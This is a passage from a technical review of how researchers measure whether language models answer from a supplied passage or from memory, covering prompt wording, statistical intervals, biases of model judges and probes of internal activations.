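In the third set-up, the researcher gave each model the same 100 questions and false sentences twice, with a different instruction each time. One instruction told the model to use only the document. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

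| Model | Followed the document when told to use only the document (%) | Followed the document when told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 71 |

GPT-5.2 lost 31 points in *Task Matters* under an instruction very similar to the one that appears to solve the problem in the left-hand column. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The false documents in *Three Regimes* were single blunt sentences, and the models answered freely. In *Task Matters*, some of the passages were deliberately absurd, and the memory answer was one of the four options. An instruction that works with one kind of passage and answer format may fail with another.

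The explanation of the older disputes is plausible but only partly tested. The experiments did not vary how convincing the document was, so that part of the argument rests on comparing earlier studies that differed in many other ways.

### Instructions that reduce the shift to memory

Basmov and colleagues used two basic prompts with GPT-4, and its score on plain contradicting passages held up under only one of them. That prompt included an instruction, marked "Important!", that the answer had to be an exact span from the text. This brings the task closer to copying, which may be why it worked, though GPT-3.5's score fell even with this prompt. The two prompts had performed about equally well on the 100 ordinary SQuAD questions that the researchers used to choose them, so testing on a standard benchmark did not reveal the difference.

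They then tried three remedies. The simplest, an instruction to ignore world knowledge and use only the text, raised most scores but did not remove the effect of memory.

The next remedy kept that instruction and added a checking step. Whenever a model gave an answer, a further prompt asked whether the text contained evidence for it, and a "no" changed the answer to an abstention. Most models improved again. However, because this step can only turn answers into abstentions, it can help with "The Deutsche Mark may be the currency of Germany now", where abstaining is right, but it cannot correct a model that wrongly replied "None" to the plain statement. Basmov and colleagues compared the remedies by their average scores on altered passages only, where a checker that always found no evidence would score 100. A tester who adds such a step also needs to check scores on answerable passages.

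The third remedy combined the instruction with a request to think step by step. On the 100 SQuAD questions, every model did better with this combination than with the instruction alone. On the altered passages, it helped GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 but made Mixtral worse. Under all three remedies, the models still did worse, and were still more affected by memory, on modal verbs and conditionals than on plain statements and negation.

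Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same limits in *CUB*, which compared seven techniques for controlling how models use supplied text, on 11 models including GPT-4.1. For each dataset they wrote 12 prompts, half by hand and half with chatbots, and picked the one that worked best for each model. The chosen prompts brought every model to nearly perfect scores when the supplied text was a single false statement, such as one that Barack Obama was born in France. They brought no comparable gain on Wikipedia paragraphs with a swapped name or on real evidence for fact-checking.

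This is to be expected if a prompt can stop a model from answering from memory but cannot make it read better. A one-sentence statement is hard to misread, so an instruction can fix nearly all the errors. A model may also misunderstand a long paragraph, which an instruction would not fix. The experiment does not establish this explanation, because the datasets also differ in subject and format, and swapping names can damage a paragraph.

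Hagström and colleagues also tested a more elaborate check, in which separate copies of the model judged whether the passage was relevant and whether the answer was faithful to it, and the model then revised its answer. This helped mainly when the passage was irrelevant and did little when it was relevant. For irrelevant passages, their scoring gave credit for the answer the model would have given without any passage. In a reading test, that answer comes from memory, and the model should have abstained.

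Wording the instruction more strongly does not reliably help. *Task Matters* tested three strengths of instruction on two small models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The strictest raised Mistral 7B's average score across tasks and passages from 46 to 49 per cent and lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 45 to 31. The paper concludes that the order of the scores stayed the same across wordings. But with the middle wording on the passage-only task, Mistral scored 45 per cent on supported passages and 58 on plausible contradicting ones, which reverses the order in the main results, where it scored 65 and 29.

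Changing the passage itself can greatly affect accuracy. When *Task Matters* added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, Qwen2.5 14B's passage-only accuracy rose from 70 to 86 per cent, while its memory-only accuracy fell from 26 to 4. Repeating the passage also improved passage-only scores, and interfered less with the memory-only task than the explanation did. In the 31-model replication, stating the false capital twice instead of once brought every Pythia model to 85 per cent or more. Repetition adds no information, so the gain is unlikely to come from better understanding.

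### What to fix, vary and report

To test reading, a tester should use the passage-only task and say in the prompt that the answer must come from the passage. Without that wording, a model that answers from memory has not failed to follow instructions. The reply format and the passage's length, position and number of copies should be the same for supported, contradicting and invented passages. Letting the model add that the passage is false also helps, because it then does not have to choose between endorsing the passage's claim and replying "None".

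The wording is worth varying on purpose, because the pattern across wordings is evidence in itself. Suppose a model gets these scores on invented and contradicting passages, with s, the share of correctly read questions lost through a shift to memory, estimated as before:

| Wording | Invented | Contradicting | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| "Use only the text" | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
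| "Copy the answer from the text" | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

The contradicting score more than doubles while the invented score hardly moves, so the wording is not making the passages easier to read in general. A model that gives the text answer 85 per cent of the time under one wording has probably not misread 60 per cent of the same passages under another. If both scores rose together, the better wording might be helping the model to understand the question or the reply format. The inference is weaker if the copying instruction lets the model succeed by matching words, so the tester should include some passages with "might" or "not", where copying the phrase gives the wrong answer.

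Reporting the best score from several wordings exaggerates a model's ability. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its score on 50 questions under any one wording will typically be off by about 6 points, and the best of five independent scores would average about 87. The real excess is smaller because scores from the same questions are not independent. A tester can remove it by choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. The first set needs to include passages that contradict what the model has memorised, since Basmov and colleagues' two GPT-4 prompts seemed interchangeable until they were tested on such passages.

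The published result should give the score and full prompt for every wording tried and explain how the tester chose among them. It should also state the exact model version, whether the prompt used chat formatting, how long the reply could be and whether the model could reason before answering. Readers also need separate counts of text answers, memory answers and abstentions for each wording, so they can see whether a change in wording produced more text answers or only replaced one kind of wrong reply with another.

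## Scoring the answers and checking the grader

Suppose a tester has written 100 questions, each with an invented passage and a contradicting one, and has run them all through a model with the same prompt. The tester first sorts the replies into text answers, memory answers, abstentions and everything else.

A script can sort most short replies using two lists per question. For the Deutsche Mark passage, the first list holds the text answer and its variants ("Deutsche Mark", "German mark", "DM"). The second holds the answer the tested model gave closed-book ("euro", "EUR"). A person should check any reply that matches both lists, such as "The passage gives the Deutsche Mark, but Germany uses the euro." That reply belongs with the text answers because the model correctly reported the answer in the passage.

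### From counts to causes

Say that the model gets 90 of the 100 invented passages right. On the contradicting passages it gives 63 text answers, 17 abstentions, 12 memory answers and 8 other replies. The share of correctly read questions lost through a shift to memory is then:

s = 1 − 63 ÷ 90 = 0.30

If the model understood the contradicting passages as often as the invented ones, it understood about 90 of them. About 27 of its 37 errors would then come from answering from memory instead of from the passage, and the other 10 from misreading.

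The replies provide a rough check, since the model gave 29 abstentions and memory answers, close to the estimate of 27. The numbers can differ because a model that misreads a passage may also abstain or fall back on memory. If all 8 "other" replies are misreadings, the remaining 2 misreadings are among the 29. A large mismatch, such as 25 "other" replies on the contradicting passages and only 10 errors on the invented ones, would be reason to suspect that the editing garbled the passages or that the clash made the model misread them.

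The memorization ratio for this model is only 12 ÷ 75 = 0.16, because it leaves out the 17 abstentions. The ratio would have been 0 if all 29 replies had been abstentions, and 0.32 if all 29 had been memory answers. In all three cases, s is 0.30.

### How much of this could be chance

A score on 100 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all the similar questions the tester might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For answers marked 0 or 1, a simple 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions.

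That formula works badly when n is small or p is close to 1. A model with 50 right out of 50 would get an interval of zero width, as if its perfection were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n), with z = 1.96

The 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 79 to 96 per cent for 45 correct answers out of 50, and from about 93 to 100 per cent for 50 out of 50.

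In the example with 100 questions, the interval is 83 to 94 per cent for the invented score and 53 to 72 for the contradicting one. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is real, but its size is uncertain.

Each question should appear in every version, partly because questions differ in difficulty. If the contradicting set happened to contain the harder questions, the model would do worse on it even without any conflict. Using the same questions in both versions also makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can take the difference question by question. Suppose the 100 questions come out like this:

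| | Right on contradicting | Wrong on contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| Right on invented | 61 | 29 |
| Wrong on invented | 2 | 8 |

The difference is +1 for 29 questions, −1 for 2 and 0 for the other 69, an average of 0.27. Miller's formula for paired scores divides the variance of these differences by n and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.049 and an interval of 17 to 37 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 16 to 38, so pairing narrows the interval only slightly here. It helps more when the same questions tend to be easy for the model in both versions.

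The same table gives an interval for s of about 0.19 to 0.39. With 50 questions in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.14 to 0.43. Fifty questions are therefore enough to show that a shift to memory this large exists, but hardly enough to distinguish a model that loses a fifth of its correct readings from one that loses two fifths.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more questions. If a clash makes a model get 9 questions in every hundred wrong that it would otherwise get right, and 4 right that it would otherwise get wrong, its score falls by 5 points, and the tester needs about 400 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

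Asking several questions about each passage is an easy way to reach 400 questions, but they give less information than 400 questions about separate passages, because a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss all the questions about it. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test of this kind, and got 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping of questions by passage and 0.44 when he ignored it.

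Repeating each question also helps only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, averaging four replies per question halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Comparing several models also makes it more likely that some will appear to differ by chance. Six equally good models make 15 pairs, so on average nearly one pair will appear to differ at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

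### Assumptions that could spoil the estimate

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the reasoning used to derive s = 0.30 from 63 and 90. The table shows how the estimate changes if an assumption fails.

| What might be true | New value of s |
|---|---|
| The clash makes the model misread 10 more passages | 0.21 |
| Odd names, not misreading, caused 5 of the 10 errors on invented passages | 0.34 |
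| 20 of the "contradicting" passages do not clash with anything the model believes | 0.38 |
| The model gives the text answer by luck on one misread question in five | 0.31 |
| Three of the 8 "other" replies are the text answer in different words | 0.27 |

Checking the model's beliefs first prevents the error in the third row, but counting replies cannot rule out the error in the first row. A careful tester can report s as 0.30 "if the model reads both versions equally well" and also give the range from the table.

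### A grader with its own memory

The two word lists fail when replies run to several sentences. People can mark these replies, but a large test may produce thousands, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. They give it the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct. The judge learned from much the same text as the model it is marking, so if the reference answer is "Deutsche Mark", the judge faces a knowledge conflict too.

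*Task Matters* ran into this while building its tests. One of its source datasets came with a model judge, and the researchers noticed that the judge's marks seemed to suffer from the same conflicts they wanted to study. Two annotators with expertise in language processing labelled 50 free-text replies as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the same instructions as the judge, GPT-4o. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

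kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, and GPT-4o averaged 0.79 with them.

That gap is weak evidence by itself. If chance agreement was 40 per cent, a kappa of 0.90 means the same label on about 47 of the 50 replies, and 0.79 means about 44. A difference of three replies could easily be luck. But the researchers had tried several prompts for the judge and kept the one that agreed best with people, so 0.79 probably overstates the judge's agreement with them.

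One disagreement involved the question of whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage says you usually can, and recommends sandpaper for the decay and a few drops of motor oil for the pain. The reference answer is "Yes". The tested model repeated the passage's claim and its motor oil advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, even though it acknowledged that the reply described most tooth pain as treatable at home. *Task Matters* attributes the verdict to the judge's own knowledge. An aversion to harmful advice might explain it equally well, but either way the judge graded the reply against something other than the reference. The researchers switched to multiple-choice questions.

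Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested the same problem on a larger scale, with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and wrote a reply that agreed with it. In one case the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the new reference and the reply give "Bing Russell". The judge only has to check that they match. When prompted to reason first, GPT-4o wrote that the correct answer was Shere Khan and marked the reply incorrect.

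The table shows how often some of the judges accepted a matching reply to questions from Natural Questions. The random references were answers of the same type taken from other questions, and GPT-5 wrote the plausible ones.

| Judge | True reference (%) | Plausible false reference (%) | Random false reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 71.2 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
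| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.9 | 94.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.9 | 96.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 |

When the researchers used the judge's own closed-book answer as the false reference, the difference between true and false references almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the marking instructions and failed mainly when the reference clashed with what they had learned.

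Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference narrowed the gap between its accuracy on true and false references from 37.3 to 22.5 points with random references, but only from 13.0 to 11.2 with plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible references and widened it for random ones. The two strongest judges in the table had almost no trouble with false references, but the weaker ones include models that researchers used as judges for years.

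### What a biased judge does to the example

If the judge on the 100-question test behaves roughly like GPT-4o with plausible references, it accepts 95 per cent of right answers on invented passages and 71 per cent on contradicting ones, and it accepts 3 per cent of wrong answers on both. The expected score then falls from 90 to 86 on invented passages and from 63 to 46 on contradicting ones, which raises s from 0.30 to 0.47. The tested model's answers are the same, but s now includes the judge's shift to memory as well as the model's.

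A judge can also accept replies it should reject. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.5 per cent of the replies that matched a plausible false reference, but it also accepted 44 per cent of those that gave the original, true answer. Such a judge would mark some answers from memory as correct, making the shift to memory look smaller than it is.

### Three kinds of data and two judges

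Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found that the choice of judge can determine whether a conflict effect looks large or negligible. In their task, a model receives facts in the form "subject | relation | object" and has to express all of them in sentences, adding nothing.

The facts came from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge, based on Wikipedia articles. The team chose local facts because models are less likely to have memorized them. They made counterfactual versions (contradicting passages) by swapping in other real names, dates and places of the same type, and fictional versions (invented passages) by swapping in made-up ones. The full set had 1,023 factual items, 912 counterfactual items and 912 fictional items.

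Nine open models, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 122B, wrote sentences for every item in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. This produced 102,492 outputs, too many to mark by hand, so the team had model judges score each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data. To choose among judges, four annotators from the team scored 540 outputs and later another 108. They also used the first set, but not the second, to improve the judge's prompt.

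The agreement figures below are a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The last column shows the counterfactual penalty, which is the average score on factual items minus the average on counterfactual ones, for the 912 items that exist in all three versions. Only two judges scored the full set.

| Judge | Agreement with people, 540 outputs | Agreement with people, 108 new outputs | Counterfactual penalty |
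|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 0.177 |

The two judges graded the same sentences, but DeepSeek's penalty is 3.6 times Kimi's. The team had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek on the 540 outputs. On new outputs, DeepSeek's agreement with people fell sharply while Kimi's held, so the team used Kimi as the main judge. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but was too expensive.

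When Kimi was the judge, the average scores were 4.49 for factual items, 4.46 for fictional and 4.44 for counterfactual. The differences are larger than chance would produce, but the largest, 0.049, is about one per cent of the scale. The judges also disagreed about the kind of error. In the outputs of the two largest models, DeepSeek reported unsupported claims in 3.2 per cent of the cases that the writing model had classed as factual and 10.7 per cent of those it had classed as counterfactual. Kimi reported them in 0.6 and 0.7 per cent.

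Even the small penalty for counterfactual items may come from the judge, Kimi. On the outputs that people had also marked, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 for factual items, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. Its scores were therefore biased towards factual items over counterfactual ones by 0.19, about four times the penalty. Subtracting this bias would make counterfactual items score slightly better than factual ones, but the correction can't be applied directly to the full results because the team deliberately filled the marked sample with poor outputs. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that they cannot cleanly separate the effect from the judge's bias or from the general difficulty of writing sentences about odd facts.

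### What the small penalty means for other studies

The result does not show that knowledge conflicts are harmless, because the facts were obscure and many of the counterfactual items may not have contradicted anything the models knew. When the team asked the models to class each item as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best model was right 54.2 per cent of the time, and the small ones did about as well as guessing. Grouping the outputs by the models' own classifications is a fairer test. With that grouping, the two largest models scored 4.94 on items they classed as factual and 4.92 on items they classed as counterfactual. But a model can class an item as counterfactual without having a different answer in memory.

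The task was also close to copying, which *Task Matters* had found to be almost unaffected by conflicts. Most outputs scored near the top of the scale, and both judges gave 70 per cent of them a 5.

An average can hide rare but complete failures. If one output in 80 drops from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.05. In one such failure, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true year, 1620. In another, it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Adding an instruction to treat every fact as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012.

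The study undermines claims of large conflict effects that rest on a single model judge. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, the team would have reported a clear conflict effect. The judge's overall agreement with people would not have exposed the error, because its scores on the first sample were within one point of the human scores 81 per cent of the time.

The large effects that Longpre and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Basmov and colleagues found do not have this weakness, because all three teams marked answers against fixed strings or options. The claims most at risk concern long free-text replies, where the reported effect is a few points and a single model did all the marking.

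Larger tests do not solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows with simulations that the uncertainty from choosing a particular judge and prompt stays the same however many items the judge marks. Marking more items narrows the interval around each judge's figure, but the figures can still be far apart.

### Checking a judge

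The easiest check needs no human marking. For each question in the test, the tester writes one reply that gives the text answer and one that gives the memory answer, and asks the judge to mark both against the text answer. For an invented passage, any wrong name can stand in for the memory answer. The judge should accept the first reply and reject the second for both invented and contradicting passages. This check applies the design of Lee, Hwang and colleagues to the tester's own questions. A judge that accepts 95 per cent of the text answers for one kind of passage and 71 per cent for the other fails the check.

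Rewording the judge's task may also help. The tester can present the text answer and the memory answer as "answer 1" and "answer 2", in random order, and ask whether the reply gives the first, the second, both or neither, rather than whether it is correct. The judge then doesn't have to call a false statement correct, and its output is already in the categories needed to estimate s.

Constructed replies are tidier than real ones, so people should still mark a sample of the model's actual replies, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include enough replies from each version to compare the judge's errors between them, and it should be separate from the sample used to tune the prompt. About 50 right answers of each kind are enough to detect a difference as large as 95 versus 71 per cent, but detecting a difference of 95 versus 90 per cent takes about 430 of each.

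The human marks can also correct the judge's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. If a is the share of right replies that the judge accepts and b is the share of wrong replies that it rejects, then:

corrected score = (judge's score + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

In the example, the judge's score on contradicting passages was 0.458 before rounding, with a = 0.71 and b = 0.97. The corrected score is 0.428 ÷ 0.68, or 0.63, which matches the true score.

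The correction works only if a and b are measured on the same kind of passage as the score being corrected. If the tester measures them on invented passages, where a is 0.95, and uses them for both versions, the corrected contradicting score is 0.428 ÷ 0.92, or 0.47. The estimate of s is then 0.48, no better than the uncorrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake in comparisons of two models. On biology questions, using one model's error rates for both made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler recommends calculating a + b − 1 separately for each thing being compared, and distrusting any shared correction if the values differ, as they do here (0.92 for invented passages and 0.68 for contradicting ones).

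Kochelka and colleagues also ran each judge twice with the same prompt to see how much its scores varied by chance, then told it whether each item was factual, fictional or counterfactual. DeepSeek changed 11.1 per cent of its scores on the rerun and 23.5 per cent after the disclosure, when its agreement with people also got worse. Kimi changed 8.9 per cent and 11.1 per cent respectively. If a judge's scores depend on being told that a statement is false, they reflect more than faithfulness to the input.

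All this work is wasted on a small test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that a judge with error rates of 30 and 10 per cent may need about 200 human marks to bring the interval below 10 points, even with unlimited replies to judge. The 100 questions in two versions produce 200 replies, most of them a few words long. A person can mark them all in an afternoon, and should publish the replies with the marks so that others can mark them again.

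## Looking for the passage's answer inside the model

If Basmov and colleagues' working hypothesis is right, the network should contain some trace of the text's answer even when the model replies "None" or "The Euro". Finding that trace would partly address the objection that nobody can check a claim of hidden understanding.

A language model processes text in layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers called activations, and every layer adjusts these numbers by adding to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activations into a score for each token it could write next. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. A head might bring "Deutsche Mark" from the passage to the end of the question, where the model forms its reply.

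### Reading off the favoured answer

Researchers can apply the conversion into scores after any layer to see which answer scores higher at that point. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) did this with GPT-2, an early small model, on prompts that contained a false statement. The scores of the true answer and the false one from the prompt both rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, and the false answer scored higher after the fifth layer.

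A rising score for the text answer may mean only that the network is about to repeat a word. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original results, then reworded the prompts so that they no longer repeated the false statement verbatim. The false answer's score dropped markedly, so part of the original effect probably came from copying.

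### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one kind of information in a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many prompts, record the activations at one layer, and label each prompt, for example "conflict" or "no conflict". They train the classifier to predict the label from the activations and test it on new prompts. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain information about the label.

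Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, asked Llama 3 8B questions without a passage. They then supplied passages that either supported or contradicted its answers, including Longpre and colleagues' name-swapped ones, and recorded the activations just before the model wrote its first word. In the early layers, their probe could not distinguish the two kinds of passage. Its accuracy began to rise around the eighth layer and peaked at about 90 per cent around the fourteenth.

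They trained another probe on the contradicting passages alone, to predict whether the model would give the text answer or the memory answer. This probe improved until about the sixteenth layer. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model chooses a source after it has registered the conflict, which fits Basmov and colleagues' hypothesis. But the layer at which a probe does best is only rough evidence of when the network makes a decision.

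Detecting a conflict also requires less than understanding the passage. The probe outputs only "conflict" or "no conflict", not the passage's answer, "Deutsche Mark". An unexpected name near the words "currency of Germany" might be enough to trigger a "conflict" output, whether the sentence says the Deutsche Mark is the currency or only that it may be. The probe could also have picked up clumsy editing, since readers in Longpre and colleagues' study found 16 per cent of such swapped passages not fluent.

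Probes trained on one subject can fail on another. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners to tell whether a Llama 3 model's reply drew on memory or on the prompt. They then tested them on programming tasks in which the prompt declared a familiar Python function obsolete. The probes did very well on the subjects they were trained on, but on the programming tasks their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in most layers, peaking at 80.65 per cent in the largest model.

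A probe for whether a claim is true according to the text would come closer to testing comprehension. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes that predict whether a sentence is true by placing supporting or contradicting sentences before it. The probes generally responded to the added sentences, but often also to ones that should have made no difference.

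### Information the model does not use

Even a probe that finds the right answer does not show that the model uses it. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models either 30 documents, one of which answered the question, or 100 pairs of random codes to search. They used probes to predict where the relevant item was. For the codes, the probe at the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong answer or replied that the item was missing. Lu and colleagues caution that a model may know where an answer is and still be unable to use it.

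The model could not have memorized random codes, so memory did not cause those errors. A model can therefore find the answer in a text and still reply incorrectly without any knowledge conflict. This matters for r, the share of passages a model reads correctly, because such errors count as misreadings in the score on invented passages.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar gap in Pythia 1.4B. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 prompts wrong, and on 225 of those a probe picked out the right task. Guessing among the six tasks would have been right on about 45 of them.

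Part of this success may come from the wording the probe was trained on. In a separate experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha used different wordings for training and testing and read only the final layer. The probe was right in 14 per cent of the cases the model got wrong, no better than guessing among the six tasks. It had few training examples, so the change in wording may not be the only cause of the drop.

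They also give a logical example of how a model can encode information without using it in its answer, and it applies to the currency question. Suppose a model always scores "euro" at 0, and scores "Deutsche Mark" at −1 when the passage names the mark and −2 when it names the euro. The model always replies "euro", because 0 is the higher score. But anyone who saw the score for "Deutsche Mark" could always tell which currency the passage named.

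Changing the activations is a better test of whether the model uses the information than probing them. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at positions where swapping the activations had no effect on the output. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests also running the same probe on fixed word representations that no language model has processed. If the probe still succeeds, the words alone may explain its accuracy.

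### A switch between passage and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the part of a language model that controls whether it answers from a passage or from what it learned in training. They gave a model a false passage, such as one placing Paris in England, and asked a question, such as where Paris is. They told the model either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. The model got credit for a passage and question only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

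The training set had 2,048 examples, with false paragraphs written by a language model. After training, the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B got 85 to 95 per cent of pairs right. Minder and colleagues then located the decision in Llama in three steps:

1. They ran the model twice on the same passage and question, changing only the instruction.
2. They copied activations from one run into the other, a few layers at a time, until the answer flipped. Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16, at the last token, was enough.
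3. They searched the activations at layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and activations can have more or less of it.

To operate the switch, they removed whatever amount of this pattern the activations had and added a fixed amount:

new activations = old activations − (part along *u*) + *c* × *u*

Here *u* is the direction, and *c* is 6 for the passage or −6 for memory. They deleted the instruction from the prompt, so only the switch indicated which source to use. The trained model got 83 per cent of pairs right this way, compared with 95 per cent with the instruction. The same direction worked on the ordinary Llama assistant, which had never trained on the task. It got 73 per cent of pairs right, much better than with written instructions. Gemma and Mistral each had their own direction that worked similarly.

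### Whether the model had read the passage

The value of *c* is the same for every passage, so it contains no information about whether the answer is "England" or "Deutsche Mark". If turning the switch changes "The Euro" to "Deutsche Mark", the later layers must have got the new answer from the passage. The model therefore had what it needed to give the text answer, and its earlier reply doesn't show that it couldn't.

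But the model may answer from memory without having worked out the passage's answer. When Minder and colleagues read off the favoured answer layer by layer, the passage's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, well after the model had chosen which source to use. They suspect that layer 24 retrieves one answer or the other, depending on that choice. If so, a model set to use memory might never retrieve the passage's answer, even though the passage is in its input.

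Zhao and colleagues' probe detected conflicts by about layer 14 of a similar model, so some information about the passage's answer must be present early. Both results can be right, because reading off scores reveals only information that is ready to be output as a word, while a probe can find it in other forms.

The switch could help show whether the model's score falls from 0.90 on invented passages to 0.63 on contradicting ones because it answers from memory or because it misreads the passage. If it was answering from memory, setting the switch to the passage should raise the contradicting score to about 0.90. If the score stays near 0.63, the contradiction may have caused misreading, or the switch may not have worked. Even a full recovery would leave some doubt, because the switch might also prevent misreading.

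Another problem is copying, since Minder and colleagues report that the switch works best when the passage states the answer outright. In their arithmetic test, models did better when the passage gave a false result for the whole sum than when it changed only one step, such as 5 + 1 = 8, and left the model to work out the rest. The switch still carried over to passages that need an extra step of reasoning, such as one saying that London is in France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. They did not test passages containing "not" or "might".

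### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that attention heads do not divide into some that supply the answer from memory and others that supply the passage's answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) had proposed this division, which would let a tester switch off the memory heads to see what answer the model had taken from the passage. Earlier researchers had used only single-sentence conflicts, so Li, Chen and Tong added persuasive false paragraphs.

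They switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 2B, using questions about capital cities. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the passage's answer in the single-sentence test.

| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
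| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four had the opposite effect when the passage was a paragraph. The effects were not additive either. With a false paragraph, changing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the memory answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues argue that the same heads carry information from both memory and the passage, and that what a head does depends on what earlier layers pass to it. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that heads were far less specialized in Llama 3.1 8B than in the older models.

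Li and colleagues' own method runs the model twice. It records the output of a few reliable heads on the first run, then adds a scaled copy of it on the second. On Longpre and colleagues' swapped passages, this raised Gemma's share of text answers from 38.7 to 58.4 per cent, Llama 2 7B's from 24.5 to 49.5 and Llama 3 8B's from 18.5 to 35.3. Lucky answers aside, Gemma could therefore get the text answer from at least 58 per cent of the passages, although it ordinarily gave that answer for 39 per cent. The remaining 42 per cent may include misreadings, garbled passages and cases where the method failed.

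The method also works in the other direction. With the false paragraphs, Gemma gave the memory answer only 0.2 per cent of the time, but the method raised this to 73.4 per cent. The facts were still available to the model even when they did not appear in its replies.

*Three Regimes* summarises work by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025) that describes two ways a model can fail to give the passage's answer. Attention heads may not retain what they took from the passage while the model writes, or later parts of the network may overwrite it with memory. Either could produce "The Euro", but only the overwriting is clearly a shift to memory.

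### Disturbing the use of the passage

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (October 2026), Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues studied the "dark space", the directions in the activations that have almost no effect on the scores for the next word. Reading off the favoured answer misses these directions almost entirely. In four middle layers, they shuffled this part of the activations among the tokens of each prompt, then checked whether the model still rated the right answer above an alternative. In tests with a passage, the right answer was the one the passage gave. As a control, they shuffled other directions, which did the same general damage to the model's language.

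The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B, as the share of questions on which it preferred the right answer.

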